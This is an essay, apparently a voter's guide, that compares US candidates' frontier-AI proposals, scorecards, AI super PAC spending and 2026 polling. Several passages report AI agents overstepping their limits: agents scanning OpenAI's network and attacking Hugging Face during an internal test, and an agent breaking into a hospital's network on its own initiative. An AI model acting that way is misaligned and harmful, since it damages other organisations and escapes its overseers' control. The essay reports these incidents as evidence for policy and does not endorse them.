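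A lasting national limit could do much more. If a developer's computing power doubled every year instead of every six months, after two years it would have four times as much as today instead of 16 times. By the same assumption, its research capacity would be half what it would have been without the limit. A limit on new chips would also make a mutual pause with China last longer. But developers would still get stronger models from the same chips by improving their training methods. A limit in America alone would also encourage companies to build abroad, where American inspectors have less access.

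Local limits could make a treaty harder to enforce. If towns accept only small sites, developers may spread their chips over many buildings that inspectors can't identify as data centres from satellite images. Anyone who wants inspectors to count chips should prefer a few large, registered data centres.

People also oppose data centres because they fear higher electricity bills or want a say in what happens to their town. Those are good reasons to regulate data centres, but they are separate from frontier risk. A data centre can still be used to train a dangerous model if its owner pays for the power lines and the neighbours approve. A candidate who worries about prices should promise that large users will pay for the grid upgrades they need, and one who worries about consent should promise a public vote on each site.

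A candidate who wants to use data-centre policy to reduce frontier risk could propose conditions on construction permits. These might require the operator to tell the state how many AI chips it installs and which developers rent them, and to build in the separate power controls needed for an emergency shutdown. Setting these conditions is mostly a job for state legislators or Congress, because California and Illinois restrict what cities may require of frontier developers.

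## The questions applied to real platforms

Few politicians have answered all seven questions in public. The six compared below include a state legislator who wrote a frontier AI law, a congressman with a federal bill, and a vice president who distrusts calls for regulation. Their proposals take different forms, and a voter can expect more detail from a bill, which has to define its terms, than from a rally speech.

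### Three plans for outside testing

Alex Bores, a Democratic member of the New York State Assembly, published an eight-point AI plan in February 2026 while running for Congress. It covered topics from deepfakes to data centres, according to Axios' *Alex Bores, target of AI super PACs, rolls out AI plan* (2026). On frontier AI, he called for independent safety testing, confidential disclosures to regulators, and accountability for systems that cause demonstrable harm, according to Particle.news' *Bores Unveils Eight-Point National AI Plan in High-Profile NY-12 Race*. An outsider could check whether Congress had required these measures, but the Particle.news summary gives no threshold, date or penalty.

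Voters had good reason to take the plan seriously, because Bores had already written similar rules into New York's RAISE Act. In TechSpective's *Prudent Guardrails for the AI Race* (2025), he explained that the state bill applied only to companies spending more than $100 million on a model's final training run, which would have exempted start-ups and university researchers. A voter could reasonably guess that he wanted something similar from Congress.

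Bores lost his primary in the summer. In September he and the sponsors of the California and Illinois laws asked frontier developers to negotiate a shared agreement on the pace of development, with outside verification. Senator Scott Wiener's office stressed that the agreement would not replace legislation.

Mallory McMorrow, a Michigan state senator, released her plan in May during her unsuccessful campaign for the Democratic nomination for the US Senate. In *The Senate Is Sleepwalking Into AI*, McMorrow argues that frontier models "should have to pass independent safety review" before the public can use them. She would have companies report dangerous behaviour much as airlines report near misses. She would also set up a national AI laboratory, modelled on the federal laboratories that developed America's nuclear technology.

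The laboratory is the best part of the plan because it would give the government its own experts, so it wouldn't have to rely on the companies' account of their models. McMorrow also rejected the main alternatives. In Transformer's *Do voters care about existential AI risks?*, she called a moratorium "wholly irresponsible" in a global arms race and objected just as strongly to letting technology executives do whatever they want.

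The word "pass" matters because it implies that a model could fail and stay off the market, but McMorrow did not specify the pass mark or who would set it. Transformer describes reviews by a third party or the government, which are very different arrangements. McMorrow's proposed "token tax" on companies that use AI would fund programmes such as food aid and Medicaid, not the laboratory.

McMorrow's review would also come too late for dangers that arise inside the company. Helen Toner of Georgetown University, quoted on the website of the AI policy group Encode, says that rules that apply only at release would add barriers and so lengthen the period when a company has an advanced model that independent experts can't access. McMorrow could have addressed this by giving evaluators access before the company's own staff began using the model as an agent.

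The most complete of the six proposals is the FRONTIER Act, introduced by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, who also wrote the June 2026 draft on preemption. The act would require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and submit to third-party audits, according to *What They're Saying*, from Trahan's office.

The June draft already gave figures for its audits, penalties and testing budget. It would require audits twice as often as Illinois will, and it would apply to developers anywhere in the country. But it would temporarily override state laws, which could leave a gap if Congress never funded the testing.

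### Using the powers of an office

Jon Ossoff, a Democratic senator from Georgia, raised AI at a re-election rally on 13 September 2026. He said a capable president would "rush inspectors into frontier labs", defend the country against bioterrorism, demand legislation and lead the world toward a treaty. He also said a capable Congress would have AI executives testifying under oath within a week (Bluestein, Mitchell and colleagues, 2026, *Jon Ossoff calls for inspectors at AI research labs amid industry fears*).

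The AI agents' attack on Hugging Face is a good argument for on-site inspectors. The agents were undergoing an internal test, and OpenAI's staff had noticed them scanning its network two weeks earlier. An inspector could have asked then why the test was still running, which outside evaluators who see only the finished model can't do.

But Ossoff was describing what other people should do. A senator can't send inspectors into a company, and a president would need a legal basis to do so. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled that federal workplace inspectors generally need a warrant if a business refuses to let them in. Ossoff could make this his own pledge by promising a bill that names the inspecting agency, gives it a right of entry and penalizes refusal.

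Senator Jon Ossoff had already done something similar on a smaller scale in July, when he questioned the White House science office about screening orders for synthetic DNA, which a terrorist could use to build a virus. *Sen. Ossoff Raising Concerns About Bioterrorism & Biosafety Associated with Artificial Intelligence*, published by his office, reports that researchers and AI executives had asked the government to make such screening compulsory. The inquiry attracted much less attention than the rally, but it was within a senator's power, and voters can ask what came of it.

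Republicans made vague calls for action too. The day after Ossoff's speech, Mike Rogers, the party's Senate nominee in Michigan, wrote in a post that "we must slow down development of AI" so that the government could catch up (Colvin, 2026, *Potential Democratic candidates race to respond to AI threat amid Trump's dismissals*). In the quoted passage, Rogers did not say who would slow down or how anyone could tell when the government had caught up.

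As governor of the state where several of the largest developers are based, Gavin Newsom had more power to act. On 18 September he signed *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026), which set three deadlines for the state's Government Operations Agency. The agency had until 16 November to recommend changes to AI safety law. By 1 May 2027 it must publish criteria for independent verification organisations, the outside bodies that will assess AI systems under a new state law. Work on a register of AI auditors is due by 1 December 2027.

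Newsom also told the agency to study several specific changes. One would place verification organisations inside frontier developers' offices and have them check the companies' safety documents. Another would require developers to build a "kill switch" for their models and prove regularly that it works. A third would widen the definition of reportable incidents to cover the recent hacks.

The order is excellent as a promise about what state officials would do, because it names the agency, the task and the date. The agency's report came out on 18 November. But the order does not by itself impose any rule on companies. CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026) points out that it does not yet require a shutoff, so a voter who heard that Newsom had "ordered a kill switch" would have the wrong idea.

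The November report contains much more about companies. Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) describes a 48-hour deadline for reporting critical incidents, down from 15 days, and whistleblower protection for contractors and former employees. The state could order a shutdown if a company refused to contain a dangerous system. It would also license auditors and might assign them to developers itself. Rif Saurous of METR told a state Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the companies they assess, which is a good reason for the state to assign them.

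It is less clear whether the new rules would cover only large developers or also companies such as a start-up that sells a homework app. Newsom's order referred to "large frontier developers", but his office described baseline standards for "all AI companies" when it announced the recommendations.

Kuang (2026) reports in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* that the bill Newsom vetoed in 2024 also contained a kill switch. A governor may sensibly change his mind after AI agents start breaking into other organisations' computers. But Newsom is a likely presidential candidate, so voters should ask whether he now thinks the veto was a mistake or that the bill was right but came too early.

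He also leaves office in January 2027, before the legislature can turn most of the recommendations into law. His successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). In a statement quoted by Lost Coast Outpost, Becerra promised to put "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority into law", which covers two of the main recommendations. He did not mention compulsory testing or limits on using AI to design AI, so Californians can't assume that he will pursue those.

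### The case for holding back

JD Vance, the vice president and a possible Republican candidate in 2028, is suspicious of AI companies that ask for regulation. In September he said their requests felt like "a bit of a Trojan horse", according to IANS's *Vance questions AI firms' push for regulation* (2026). He did not explain what he thought the companies hoped to gain. According to Stokel-Walker's *Where the candidates stand on AI* (2026), he also thinks heavy rules could help China and protect the biggest American developers from smaller competitors.

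The point about competitors has some merit, because the same compliance cost takes a much bigger share of a small developer's revenue than a large one's. A large company could sincerely want a new law for safety reasons and still gain from it. Vance also thinks AI could raise wages and create new industries. If he is right, rules that delay AI would also delay those benefits for workers.

Vance did not rule out regulation, however. He told reporters that the administration wanted to "regulate smartly" while staying ahead of China, and that Congress and the White House should agree on an approach. Both a supporter of federal licensing and someone who wanted to abolish every state AI law could use the same words. Other Trump allies have been more specific. In May, more than 60 of them, including his former adviser Steve Bannon, urged the White House to require government review of the most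 powerful models before release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Conservative group urges Trump to test most powerful AI models* (2026).

The table marks each politician on the seven questions. Bores's marks are based on press summaries of his federal plan, Newsom's on the order and the November recommendations, and Obernolte's on the June draft and the later description of his bill.

| Question | Bores | McMorrow | Ossoff | Newsom | Vance | Obernolte |
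|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must act? | In part | Answered | In part | Answered | In part | Answered |
| What must they do? | In part | Answered | In part | Answered | Open | Answered |
| Which systems? | In part | In part | In part | In part | Open | Answered |
| By when? | Open | In part | Open | In part | Open | Answered |
| Who checks? | In part | In part | In part | Answered | Open | Answered |
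| What follows a breach? | In part | In part | Open | In part | Open | Answered |
| What authority and money? | In part | In part | Open | In part | Open | Answered |

Some of these marks are close calls. McMorrow gets "in part" for timing because she would require the review before release but has set no date for the law. Newsom gets the same mark on breaches because the state could shut a model down, but the announced recommendations include no new fines. Bores would score higher if his marks counted the RAISE Act.

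Obernolte's column is full, but that doesn't make his plan the best one. Its terms are clear enough that a voter who wants states to keep their own laws can confidently reject it. Vance's column shows that a voter who agrees with him still doesn't know what he would sign, though it doesn't make him wrong about China or large companies.

### What a serious platform against new rules would contain

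A politician who shares Vance's worries could fill most of these gaps without accepting any new duty on developers. They would have to explain in their platform which existing laws cover the risk, what evidence would change the policy, and who would look for that evidence.

Existing law covers a good deal. Breaking into a computer on purpose is a federal crime, and so is developing a biological weapon. Victims can sue for negligence, and attorneys general can bring cases like California's suit against OpenAI. But criminal law leaves a gap where nobody intended the harm, because it usually requires proof of what a person knew or intended. When an AI agent breaks into a hospital's network on its own initiative, there may be no person who knew about or intended the break-in. The candidate could argue that negligence suits are enough for those cases, but should say so openly.

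Light regulation can also be stricter for some models than for others. Dave McCormick, a Republican senator from Pennsylvania, proposed in July that any review be "swift and light" unless a model posed credible biological, cyber or nuclear risks, which would call for "extraordinary scrutiny". He also suggested a body like FINRA, the private organisation that polices American stockbrokers (Office of Senator McCormick, 2026). FINRA collects fees from its members, writes rules for them and can fine or expel them. It has that power largely because federal law makes most brokers join. A candidate who wants an AI version should say whether developers could refuse to join it.

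A platform along these lines might read:

> I will vote against new duties on AI developers in the next Congress. Laws on computer crime, biological weapons and negligence already cover the harms that worry me most. I will vote to fund the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to report every six months on break-ins by AI agents and on how much the best models help people make biological weapons. If the Center confirms that an agent has shut down a hospital or part of the power grid, or that a developer has hidden two break-ins for more than 15 days, I will vote for compulsory outside testing.

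This pledge is testable and would take little to carry out. Its weakness is that the Center's officials can count only the incidents they hear about, and OpenAI took almost three months to tell Australia about the Medicare breach. The candidate might therefore need to accept one new rule, a duty to report break-ins, so that the public can tell whether the older laws are working. A candidate who rejects that duty should explain why victims, journalists and whistleblowers would bring enough cases to light without it.

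The pledge also takes effect only after something bad happens. That is sensible if the first accidents are small enough to learn from. Anyone who expects the first serious accident to be a catastrophe will find it reckless, and redrafting the pledge can't settle that disagreement.

### How the RAISE Act lost its audits

A detailed platform can change substantially before it becomes law. Bores called the first version of his RAISE Act a "simplified and streamlined" successor to the California bill that Newsom had vetoed. It would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, according to Pluribus News' *N.Y. lawmaker set to unveil AI safety bill*. In March 2025, Bores told City & State New York that each developer would need a safety plan audited by a third party.

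Transformer calls that audit a third-party safety review before a new model reached the public, but Bores's own account was more modest. In a talk published as *Frontier Model Safety*, less than two weeks before the legislature's deadline of 12 June, he said the company would choose the auditor, who would examine its safety plan. An auditor can approve a good plan without testing the model.

The legislature dropped even this version and passed a bill that month with no outside audit. Bores had consulted large developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, and he told TechCrunch that the industry refused to accept the audits (*a16z-backed super PAC is targeting Alex Bores*). That is one side's account of the negotiation, but the timing fits a common pattern in which a sponsor who needs a bill passed by a fixed date gives up whatever its opponents resist most.

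The legislature kept a seemingly stronger provision, a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million. Tech Brew's *New York could be on the verge of a milestone AI safety* (2025) gives mass casualties and billion-dollar damage as the kinds of harm involved. But the ban relied heavily on the developer's own tests. Bores told TechSpective that a company could not release a model "if their testing shows an unreasonable risk". Giving up the audit therefore weakened the ban too, because a company with poor tests would be less likely to find such a risk, and no outside auditor would notice how poor the tests were.

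The final version, from March 2026, then dropped the ban itself, along with the larger fines. It also replaced the test based on training costs with California's thresholds for computing power and revenue. A start-up that spent $200 million on a training run but had few customers would probably have met the original test, but it now avoids the heavier duties.

Bores may still have made the right trade. New York has a law and a new office that can write further rules, while Newsom vetoed the stricter California bill. The audit requirement that companies refused in 2025 also came back in three other places within about 18 months. Illinois adopted a yearly audit in July 2026, Obernolte's draft calls for two a year, and California's officials now want auditors to hold state licences.

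Anyone reading a platform should therefore treat it as an opening offer. It helps to work out which provisions depend on each other, since a release ban means little if nobody outside the company checks the tests, and which ones the candidate would refuse to give up. A pledge such as "I will vote against any testing bill that lets developers grade themselves" would tell voters more than most AI plans do about the law they are likely to get. When a sitting politician takes credit for a law, voters should read the version now in force.

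### What a campaign can take from the comparison

A small campaign can write a concrete plan. Elijah Manley, a congressional candidate in Florida, answers most of the seven questions in about 500 words of *AI Safety*, a much longer page on his campaign website. His rules would cover companies with yearly AI revenue above $500 million or yearly training costs above $1 billion. These companies would test their models for help with biological or chemical weapons, large cyberattacks, escape from human control, and the ability to speed up the development of more dangerous systems.

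Manley wants the government to fund the evaluators, and it could assign them so that companies can't pick the most lenient one. A federal agency could hold back or withdraw a model that failed evaluation. Fines would rise with a company's worldwide revenue. The agency could act only on defined violations, and companies could challenge it in court. He also lists exemptions, including start-ups, university laboratories and businesses that only use AI, which answers the most common complaint in advance.

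Manley's plan lacks three numbers that he could add in a sentence: the length of the "short, fixed deadline" it promises for incident reports, the start date for the law, and the budget for the agency.

Campaigns also tend to leave out the order in which their steps must happen. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises one framework for this, describing its obligations as "a sequence with unstated prerequisites". The framework's audits and severe-risk tests rely on methods that do not yet exist. Newsom's order handles the sequence better, because California will publish criteria for verification organisations before it requires any developer to use one. If a candidate promises compulsory testing "on day one", an evaluator can ask which tests the candidate means.

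Interest groups have their own minimum demands. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI 2026), Consumer Reports, the conservative Institute for Family Studies and other groups wrote to Senate leaders asking for binding safety standards set by the government, mandatory independent audits, and freedom for states to go further. Manley's plan meets all three demands. Obernolte's draft fails the third, though he would presumably reply that its purpose is to end the patchwork of state laws. A campaign should have an answer to each demand ready before it publishes its platform.

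A well-prepared interviewer will probably ask some of these questions:

- **What can you do without anyone else's agreement?** A senator can introduce a bill and question officials. Ossoff's speech would have been stronger with one sentence about what he would do himself.
- **What happens to a model that fails?** McMorrow's "pass" needs a pass mark, an official who sets it and a consequence.
- **Who chooses the evaluator, and who pays?** If the answer is the developer for both, the candidate should explain what keeps the evaluator honest.
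- **Does the rule apply while only the company's staff are using the model?** If it doesn't, it would have missed the Hugging Face attack.
- **What did you support or block before, and why did you change your mind?** Newsom will hear this about his 2024 veto for as long as he runs for office.
- **Which part of the plan would you trade away, and what loss would make you vote no?** Few candidates will want to reveal this during a negotiation. They can still name the one provision without which the rest would not work.
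- **What evidence would change your position?** Supporters of strict rules should expect this as much as opponents do. One good answer is an expiry date, after which the law lapses unless legislators look at the record and vote to renew it.

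## Scorecards, voter guides and campaign money

Few voters will interview a candidate, so most have to rely on someone else's judgement of the candidate's AI policy. Advocacy groups and news outlets have published scorecards and lists of questions, and two rival donor networks have spent tens of millions of dollars on their preferred candidates. Voters can use these as shortcuts, but they need to know what each one measures and who paid for it.

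### What the scorecards measure

The simplest scorecard was the *Campaign AI Scorecard* (2024) from the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that wanted the government to require safe AI. In late August 2024 the group looked at the campaign websites of 30 candidates: the presidential and vice-presidential nominees, and Senate candidates in 13 states. A candidate got red if the website did not mention AI, yellow if it mentioned AI without a specific policy proposal, and green if it made at least one specific proposal.

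The group did not judge the quality of proposals. A pledge to vote against any federal licence for AI models would have earned the same green rating as the example Senate candidate's detailed pledge on testing. A candidate who had given a long speech about AI but did not mention AI on their website would have got red. The scorecard suited its narrow purpose of getting voters to call or email candidates who had published nothing.

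The Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit co-founded by the former Google designer Tristan Harris, also judges what candidates think. Its *Voter Guide*, written for the 2026 midterms, lists five questions to ask a candidate and sketches green, yellow and red answers. The questions cover communities' say over AI, regulation, jobs, companies' responsibility for harm, and children's use of chatbots. A green answer shows that the candidate understands "the problem with AI", has workable solutions and puts the public interest first. Yellow is for candidates who know about the problem but may not understand solutions, and red is for those who dismiss it and may be repeating the industry's arguments.

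This marking scheme combines how specific a platform is with how much it agrees with the center. A voter using the guide might mark a platform red if it opposes new rules, even if it lists the existing laws it relies on, a reporting schedule, and the events that would change the candidate's vote. The center calls itself nonpartisan, which is fair as far as parties go, but it also openly says it is "pushing for real guardrails".

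Candidates can also learn the right answers in advance from the Center for Humane Technology's *AI and the 2026 U.S. Midterms*, a companion to the voter guide that advises campaigns on what to tell voters and to decline donations from AI companies. It has a section on the dangers of the most powerful systems, where the center calls for compulsory testing before release and independent audits. The voter guide has no separate question on those dangers, so a voter would have to raise them when asking about regulation.

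Newsweek's scorecard is the broadest. It covers 537 federal officials and draws on voting records, bill sponsorship and public statements, according to Newsroom America's *Newsweek Maps Congress on AI as Putin Aide Warns on Trade* (2026). Scores run from 1 ("AI Skeptic") to 5 ("AI Booster") in five categories: safety, jobs and the economy, regulation, national security, and data centres. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) reports that the parties' averages were far apart only on data centres, where Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97. On national security, their averages were 4.4 and 3.9, respectively.

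The scorecard rates sitting members of Congress, so it doesn't help voters assess a challenger who has never served there. Votes are also limited evidence, because Congress has voted on few AI measures and some of those passed almost unanimously. The law against publishing intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones, passed the House 409 to 2. The scores therefore have to depend heavily on what members say and which bills they sponsor.

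A newer site, the AI Risk Record, grades members of Congress on catastrophic risk alone. *Where does Congress stand on x-risk?* (Amram, 2026), by the site's creator, counted 42 senators and 120 representatives in the next Congress with an A or a B, meaning they had made statements that took the risk seriously. These grades are the closest match to the subject of frontier AI risk, but a senator can earn a good one by expressing concern without proposing anything.

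| Instrument | What earns a mark | Who is behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Policy, 2024 | A specific AI proposal on the campaign website | An advocacy group for AI safety laws; the scorecard lists no funder |
| Center for Humane Technology, 2026 | Answers to five questions that match the center's view of the problem | A nonprofit that runs on donations and favours regulation |
| Newsweek, 2026 | Support for AI, or scepticism about it, in five categories | A commercial news outlet |
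| AI Risk Record, 2026 | Public statements about catastrophic risk | Oz Amram, who built the site |

### Why coders disagree

In June 2026, Anusha Mathur of NOTUS, a Washington news site, sorted 256 members of Congress by whether they were generally positive about AI, generally critical, or mixed. Nearly 70 percent of Republicans were positive, and nearly 60 percent of Democrats were critical. In each party, less than 15 percent held the opposite view. She concluded that views in Congress now largely follow party lines, whereas Newsweek found the parties close on four of its five categories.

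Both can be right because they measured different things. Mathur gave each member one label for their whole attitude, even a member who fears job losses but wants to beat China. Newsweek scored those views separately. A voter who saw only the headlines could reasonably conclude either that AI divides the parties or that it doesn't.

Mathur emailed every member to check her labels. After staff for a number of Democrats objected to the word "critical", she moved about a dozen of those members to "mixed". One was Dave Min of California, who had warned at a roundtable of "a revolution on our hands" and then sent a statement that also praised AI's "tremendous innovation". This check was fair to members, but it means the final list partly reflects how they want to appear.

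Having a language model do the first round of grading makes it cheap to cover all of Congress. Amram had Claude grade every member, then checked almost all the senators' grades and changed a few. He checked the House grades less thoroughly, so a voter should read the quotations behind a representative's grade before relying on it. Another reason for a person to check the results is that Anthropic, which makes Claude, has a stake in what Congress does.

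### One candidate, several marks

Chris Gober, a lawyer for Elon Musk who ran for a Texas House seat in 2026, shows how widely the instruments' results can differ. NOTUS reported that he promised on his website to "champion smart investments in American AI infrastructure". That sentence alone would earn him at least a yellow under the Center for AI Policy's rules. A generous reader would count investing in infrastructure as a specific proposal and give him a green.

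A voter with the Center for Humane Technology's guide would probably mark the same sentence red, because it mentions none of AI's harms. The sentence would not earn an A or a B from the AI Risk Record either. It also does badly on the seven questions, because it doesn't specify who would invest, how much, or by when. A voter who wants more data centres might still prefer Gober to a rival with a detailed plan to ban them.

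Averaging several issues into one score can hide even larger differences. Suppose a scorecard takes a plain average of Newsweek's five categories. Two senators could both average 3 while differing in every category. One wants rapid data centre construction and compulsory safety testing, and scores 5 on data centres, 5 on national security, 3 on jobs, 1 on safety and 1 on regulation. The other wants to block data centres and fears for jobs but opposes any rules on developers, and scores 1, 3, 1, 5 and 5 in the same order.

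Only the safety and regulation scores would help a voter choose between candidates on frontier risk. Newsweek's data centre averages got the most attention, but a member can oppose a data centre in their district without having a view on what the models it runs can do.

### Questions from groups with a stake

Some groups question candidates directly. In February 2026 Public First Action, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safeguards, announced a questionnaire for people running for the House, the Senate, governor and attorney general. According to Axios' *Super PACs hunt for the ideal AI candidate* (2026), the questionnaire covers transparency, children, jobs, national security risks, whistleblowers, and the balance between federal and state law.

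That list is closer to the content of a serious plan than any of the scorecards, and a written answer gives voters something to quote later. But the group has ties to political committees that spend on elections, so a candidate filling in the form knows a good answer could bring helpful advertising and a bad one attacks. Publishing every answer in full would let voters look for candidates who told this group one thing and a business audience another.

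The day after the midterms, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer published *2028* (Lehane, 2026), an essay with five questions for presidential candidates. The first is "How will you make sure AI stays safe and people stay in control?" Lehane wants candidates to offer a governing philosophy, a "third path" between AI without speed limits and control by a "self-appointed elite". It is a good opening question, but a candidate could answer it at length without making a testable pledge. An interviewer should follow up by asking what OpenAI would have to do under the candidate's plan that it doesn't have to do now.

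Some voters now ask a chatbot instead. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *‘Who should I vote for?’* (2026) describes Mia Taylor, a Los Angeles voter who faced dozens of local contests and asked Claude for help, giving it a photograph of her ballot. Developers design chatbots to avoid political opinions, but the facts a chatbot includes can still favour one side, and its developer may be a donor in the race. It is safer to ask for a candidate's own words on AI, with the date and a link, and then check the quotation at the source.

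### The two super PAC networks

A super PAC is a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums but may not coordinate with a candidate. Two super PAC networks focused on AI in 2026. One of them, Leading the Future, launched in August 2025, supports light regulation and a single set of national AI rules that overrides state laws, according to *AI super PACs lost their biggest general election bet of the midterms* (Stan, 2026). The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each. Other major donors include OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna.

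Public First started a few months later to counter it, and wants stronger safeguards. Sledge (2026) reported in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that its donors include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who gave $1 million. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, the nonprofit behind the questionnaire, on condition that none of it be spent on elections. That condition may matter less than it appears to, because the gift can cover the nonprofit's other costs and free other donors' money for elections. Unlike super PACs, nonprofits of this kind generally don't have to disclose their donors.

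Each network has one arm for each party. Leading the Future's are called Think Big and American Mission, and Public First's are Jobs and Democracy PAC and Defending Our Values PAC. None of these names mentions AI, and neither did most of the networks' advertisements, which dealt with health care, the cost of living and corruption. Public First Action's first advertisement, in Tennessee, was an exception. It supported two technology bills by the Republican senator Marsha Blackburn.

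A viewer who liked a super PAC's advertisement about hospital bills learned nothing from it about the candidate's AI policy. To find out, the viewer would have had to note the sponsor's name at the end of the ad, look up its donors in federal records, and work out what those donors wanted.

News reports give widely varying sums because they count different things. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reports how much one network had raised by April. The largest figure, from Citation Needed's *Beneficiaries*, includes $42 million for Donald Trump and money for a cryptocurrency super PAC.

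| Sum | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Over $140 million | Money raised by Leading the Future and its affiliates by April 2026 | Axios |
| $50.7 million | Both networks' spending on the primaries | Sledge |
| $79 million | AI super PACs' spending on 68 House and Senate seats over the whole election cycle | Stan |
| Over $207 million | Contributions from AI industry sources to 851 candidates, party committees and super PACs | Citation Needed |

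Adding up every committee's receipts would also count some money twice. In the second quarter of 2026, Leading the Future transferred $10 million to each of its two party arms, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). That $20 million appears in the receipts of both the parent and the arms.

### What an endorsement tells a voter

The networks spent $50.7 million on primaries. The largest share, $21.3 million, went to one House primary, to support or oppose Alex Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act. By Stan's slightly higher count, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him.

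In this race, the money was a fairly good guide to Bores's position, because both networks had judged correctly that he wanted stricter rules, but it was a poor guide to his opponent's. Micah Lasher, who won, also campaigned on AI safety. A voter who assumed that Lasher sided with the industry because the industry opposed Bores would have been wrong, or at least oversimplifying.

The labels can also depend on who applies them. Molly White's Citation Needed describes Public First's Jobs and Democracy PAC as supporting "pro-artificial intelligence industry candidates", which puts it in the same broad category as Leading the Future. Public First would describe itself as a check on the industry. White's label makes sense if the source of the money is what matters, since Anthropic is an AI company and the rules it backs could burden rivals too. But it is misleading for a voter who wants to know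 which candidates favour testing.

An endorsement may rest on one narrow issue. Defending Our Values advertised for Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska, who wants to restrict foreign adversaries' access to AI chips. A politician can hold that position and still oppose every domestic rule on AI developers. Candidates can't refuse a super PAC's help the way they can return a cheque, because the group spends the money itself. But they can say publicly whether they agree with the group's aims, and voters should ask them to.

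### How the candidates they backed fared

Most of the candidates backed by the two networks won their primaries. An article posted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu reported that 25 of Leading the Future's 28 candidates had won, two had not yet had their elections, and only Jesse Jackson Jr. had lost. Public First Action had backed candidates in 11 races and won all but Bores's.

The November elections went much worse. Leading the Future's super PACs spent $4.8 million on Senator Darline Graham, a South Carolina Republican whose opponent called her "Data Center Darline", and she lost. Most Republicans whom either network supported in the closest races also lost, according to a Fortune tally that Stan cites. Chow (2026) reported in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that Democrats took control of Congress and pro-AI groups struggled to turn their spending into victories.

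Neither record shows whether the spending changed the results, because the networks often chose to support likely winners. Fox News reported that Leading the Future would spend $1.5 million on three candidates in reliably Republican districts, two of whom already had Trump's endorsement. Sledge found that only 5 percent of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October.

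A super PAC's win rate can be misleading. Suppose one super PAC backs 20 candidates who each have a 90 percent chance of winning without its help, and its advertising has no effect. About 18 of them will win. Another backs 20 candidates in even contests and raises each one's chance from 50 to 55 percent. About 11 of them will win, one more than without its help. The second group has the lower win rate, even though only its spending improved its candidates' chances.

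November's losses are just as hard to interpret. Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". But Republicans it backed also lost in the closest races, and many voters were angry about prices and corruption. If voters had mainly been punishing opponents of regulation, the Republicans Public First backed should have done noticeably better than those Leading the Future backed.

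After the election, Newsweek reported that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost were AI boosters on its scorecard, and concluded that boosters were the most likely to lose. Whether the result supports that conclusion depends on how many Republicans were boosters to begin with. If the share was 70 percent, roughly what Mathur found with her own labels, and AI had no effect on who lost, at least 13 of the 15 losers would be boosters about 13 percent of the time by chance.

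The pattern was even weaker in the Senate. Two of the five defeated Republicans, or 40 percent, had booster scores. Newsweek reported 60 percent, which is correct only if Graham counts as a third. She had no booster score, but she received a lot of money from the boosters, so checking her record would have led to a different conclusion than checking her donors.

Better evidence would come from comparing races that differed only in their advertising. Such experiments usually find small effects. Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck ran 59 randomised tests of political advertisements during the 2016 presidential campaign and found that the ads barely changed how people felt about the candidates or intended to vote. Voters know much less about candidates in a House primary, so advertising may matter more there. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Fortune (2026) after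 the New York primary that it was too early to call any of the strategies a complete success or failure.

Campaign money can also change policy without changing an election result. According to Sledge, both networks were modelled on the cryptocurrency industry's Fairshake, which built up a large fund to punish politicians who favoured tougher rules and reward possible allies in both parties. A state legislator who watched Leading the Future spend $8.1 million against Bores may quietly decide not to sponsor a testing bill, while another may notice that Bores's supporters spent almost twice as much and decide to sponsor one. By October, even Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was saying that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

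The new Congress's votes on preemption will provide some evidence of whether campaign money changes members' positions. If members whom Leading the Future supported vote for preemption more often than similar members whom the network ignored, the money may have changed their minds, or the network may have picked people who already agreed with it. Comparing each vote with what the member promised before the first advertisement ran would help distinguish the two, but only if the member had published a clear position.

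## How public attention to AI in elections has been measured

Campaign spending is a poor guide to how much voters cared about AI in 2026. Pollsters also asked voters directly, but their results look hard to reconcile. In an exit poll on 3 November, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. A week later, another pollster reported that AI had driven the votes of only 1 percent.

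The two questions measured opinion, which is what a person thinks about an issue, and salience, which is how much the issue matters to them compared with other issues. A voter may firmly believe that every frontier model needs outside testing and still choose a senator because of grocery prices. Opinion polls can show which position is popular, but only a measure of salience can suggest how many votes it might change.

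### What people think about AI

AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports a survey of 2,140 American adults conducted from 24 to 28 September. It found that 64 percent thought AI was developing too fast, 8 percent too slowly, and about a quarter at about the right pace. Among Democrats, 76 percent said "too fast", as did 54 percent of Republicans. The respondents came from a randomly recruited panel, which makes the sample more reliable than one of volunteers, and the margin of error was 2.9 points.

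People can say AI is developing too fast without supporting a particular policy. Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026) quotes an October CNBC poll that asked about policy choices. Among supporters of Trump's MAGA movement, 55 percent wanted companies to keep developing advanced AI while Congress worked on rules, and 27 percent wanted a pause. The two polls aren't directly comparable because MAGA supporters are a narrower group than all Republicans, but a candidate shouldn't assume that everyone who finds the pace too fast would support stopping.

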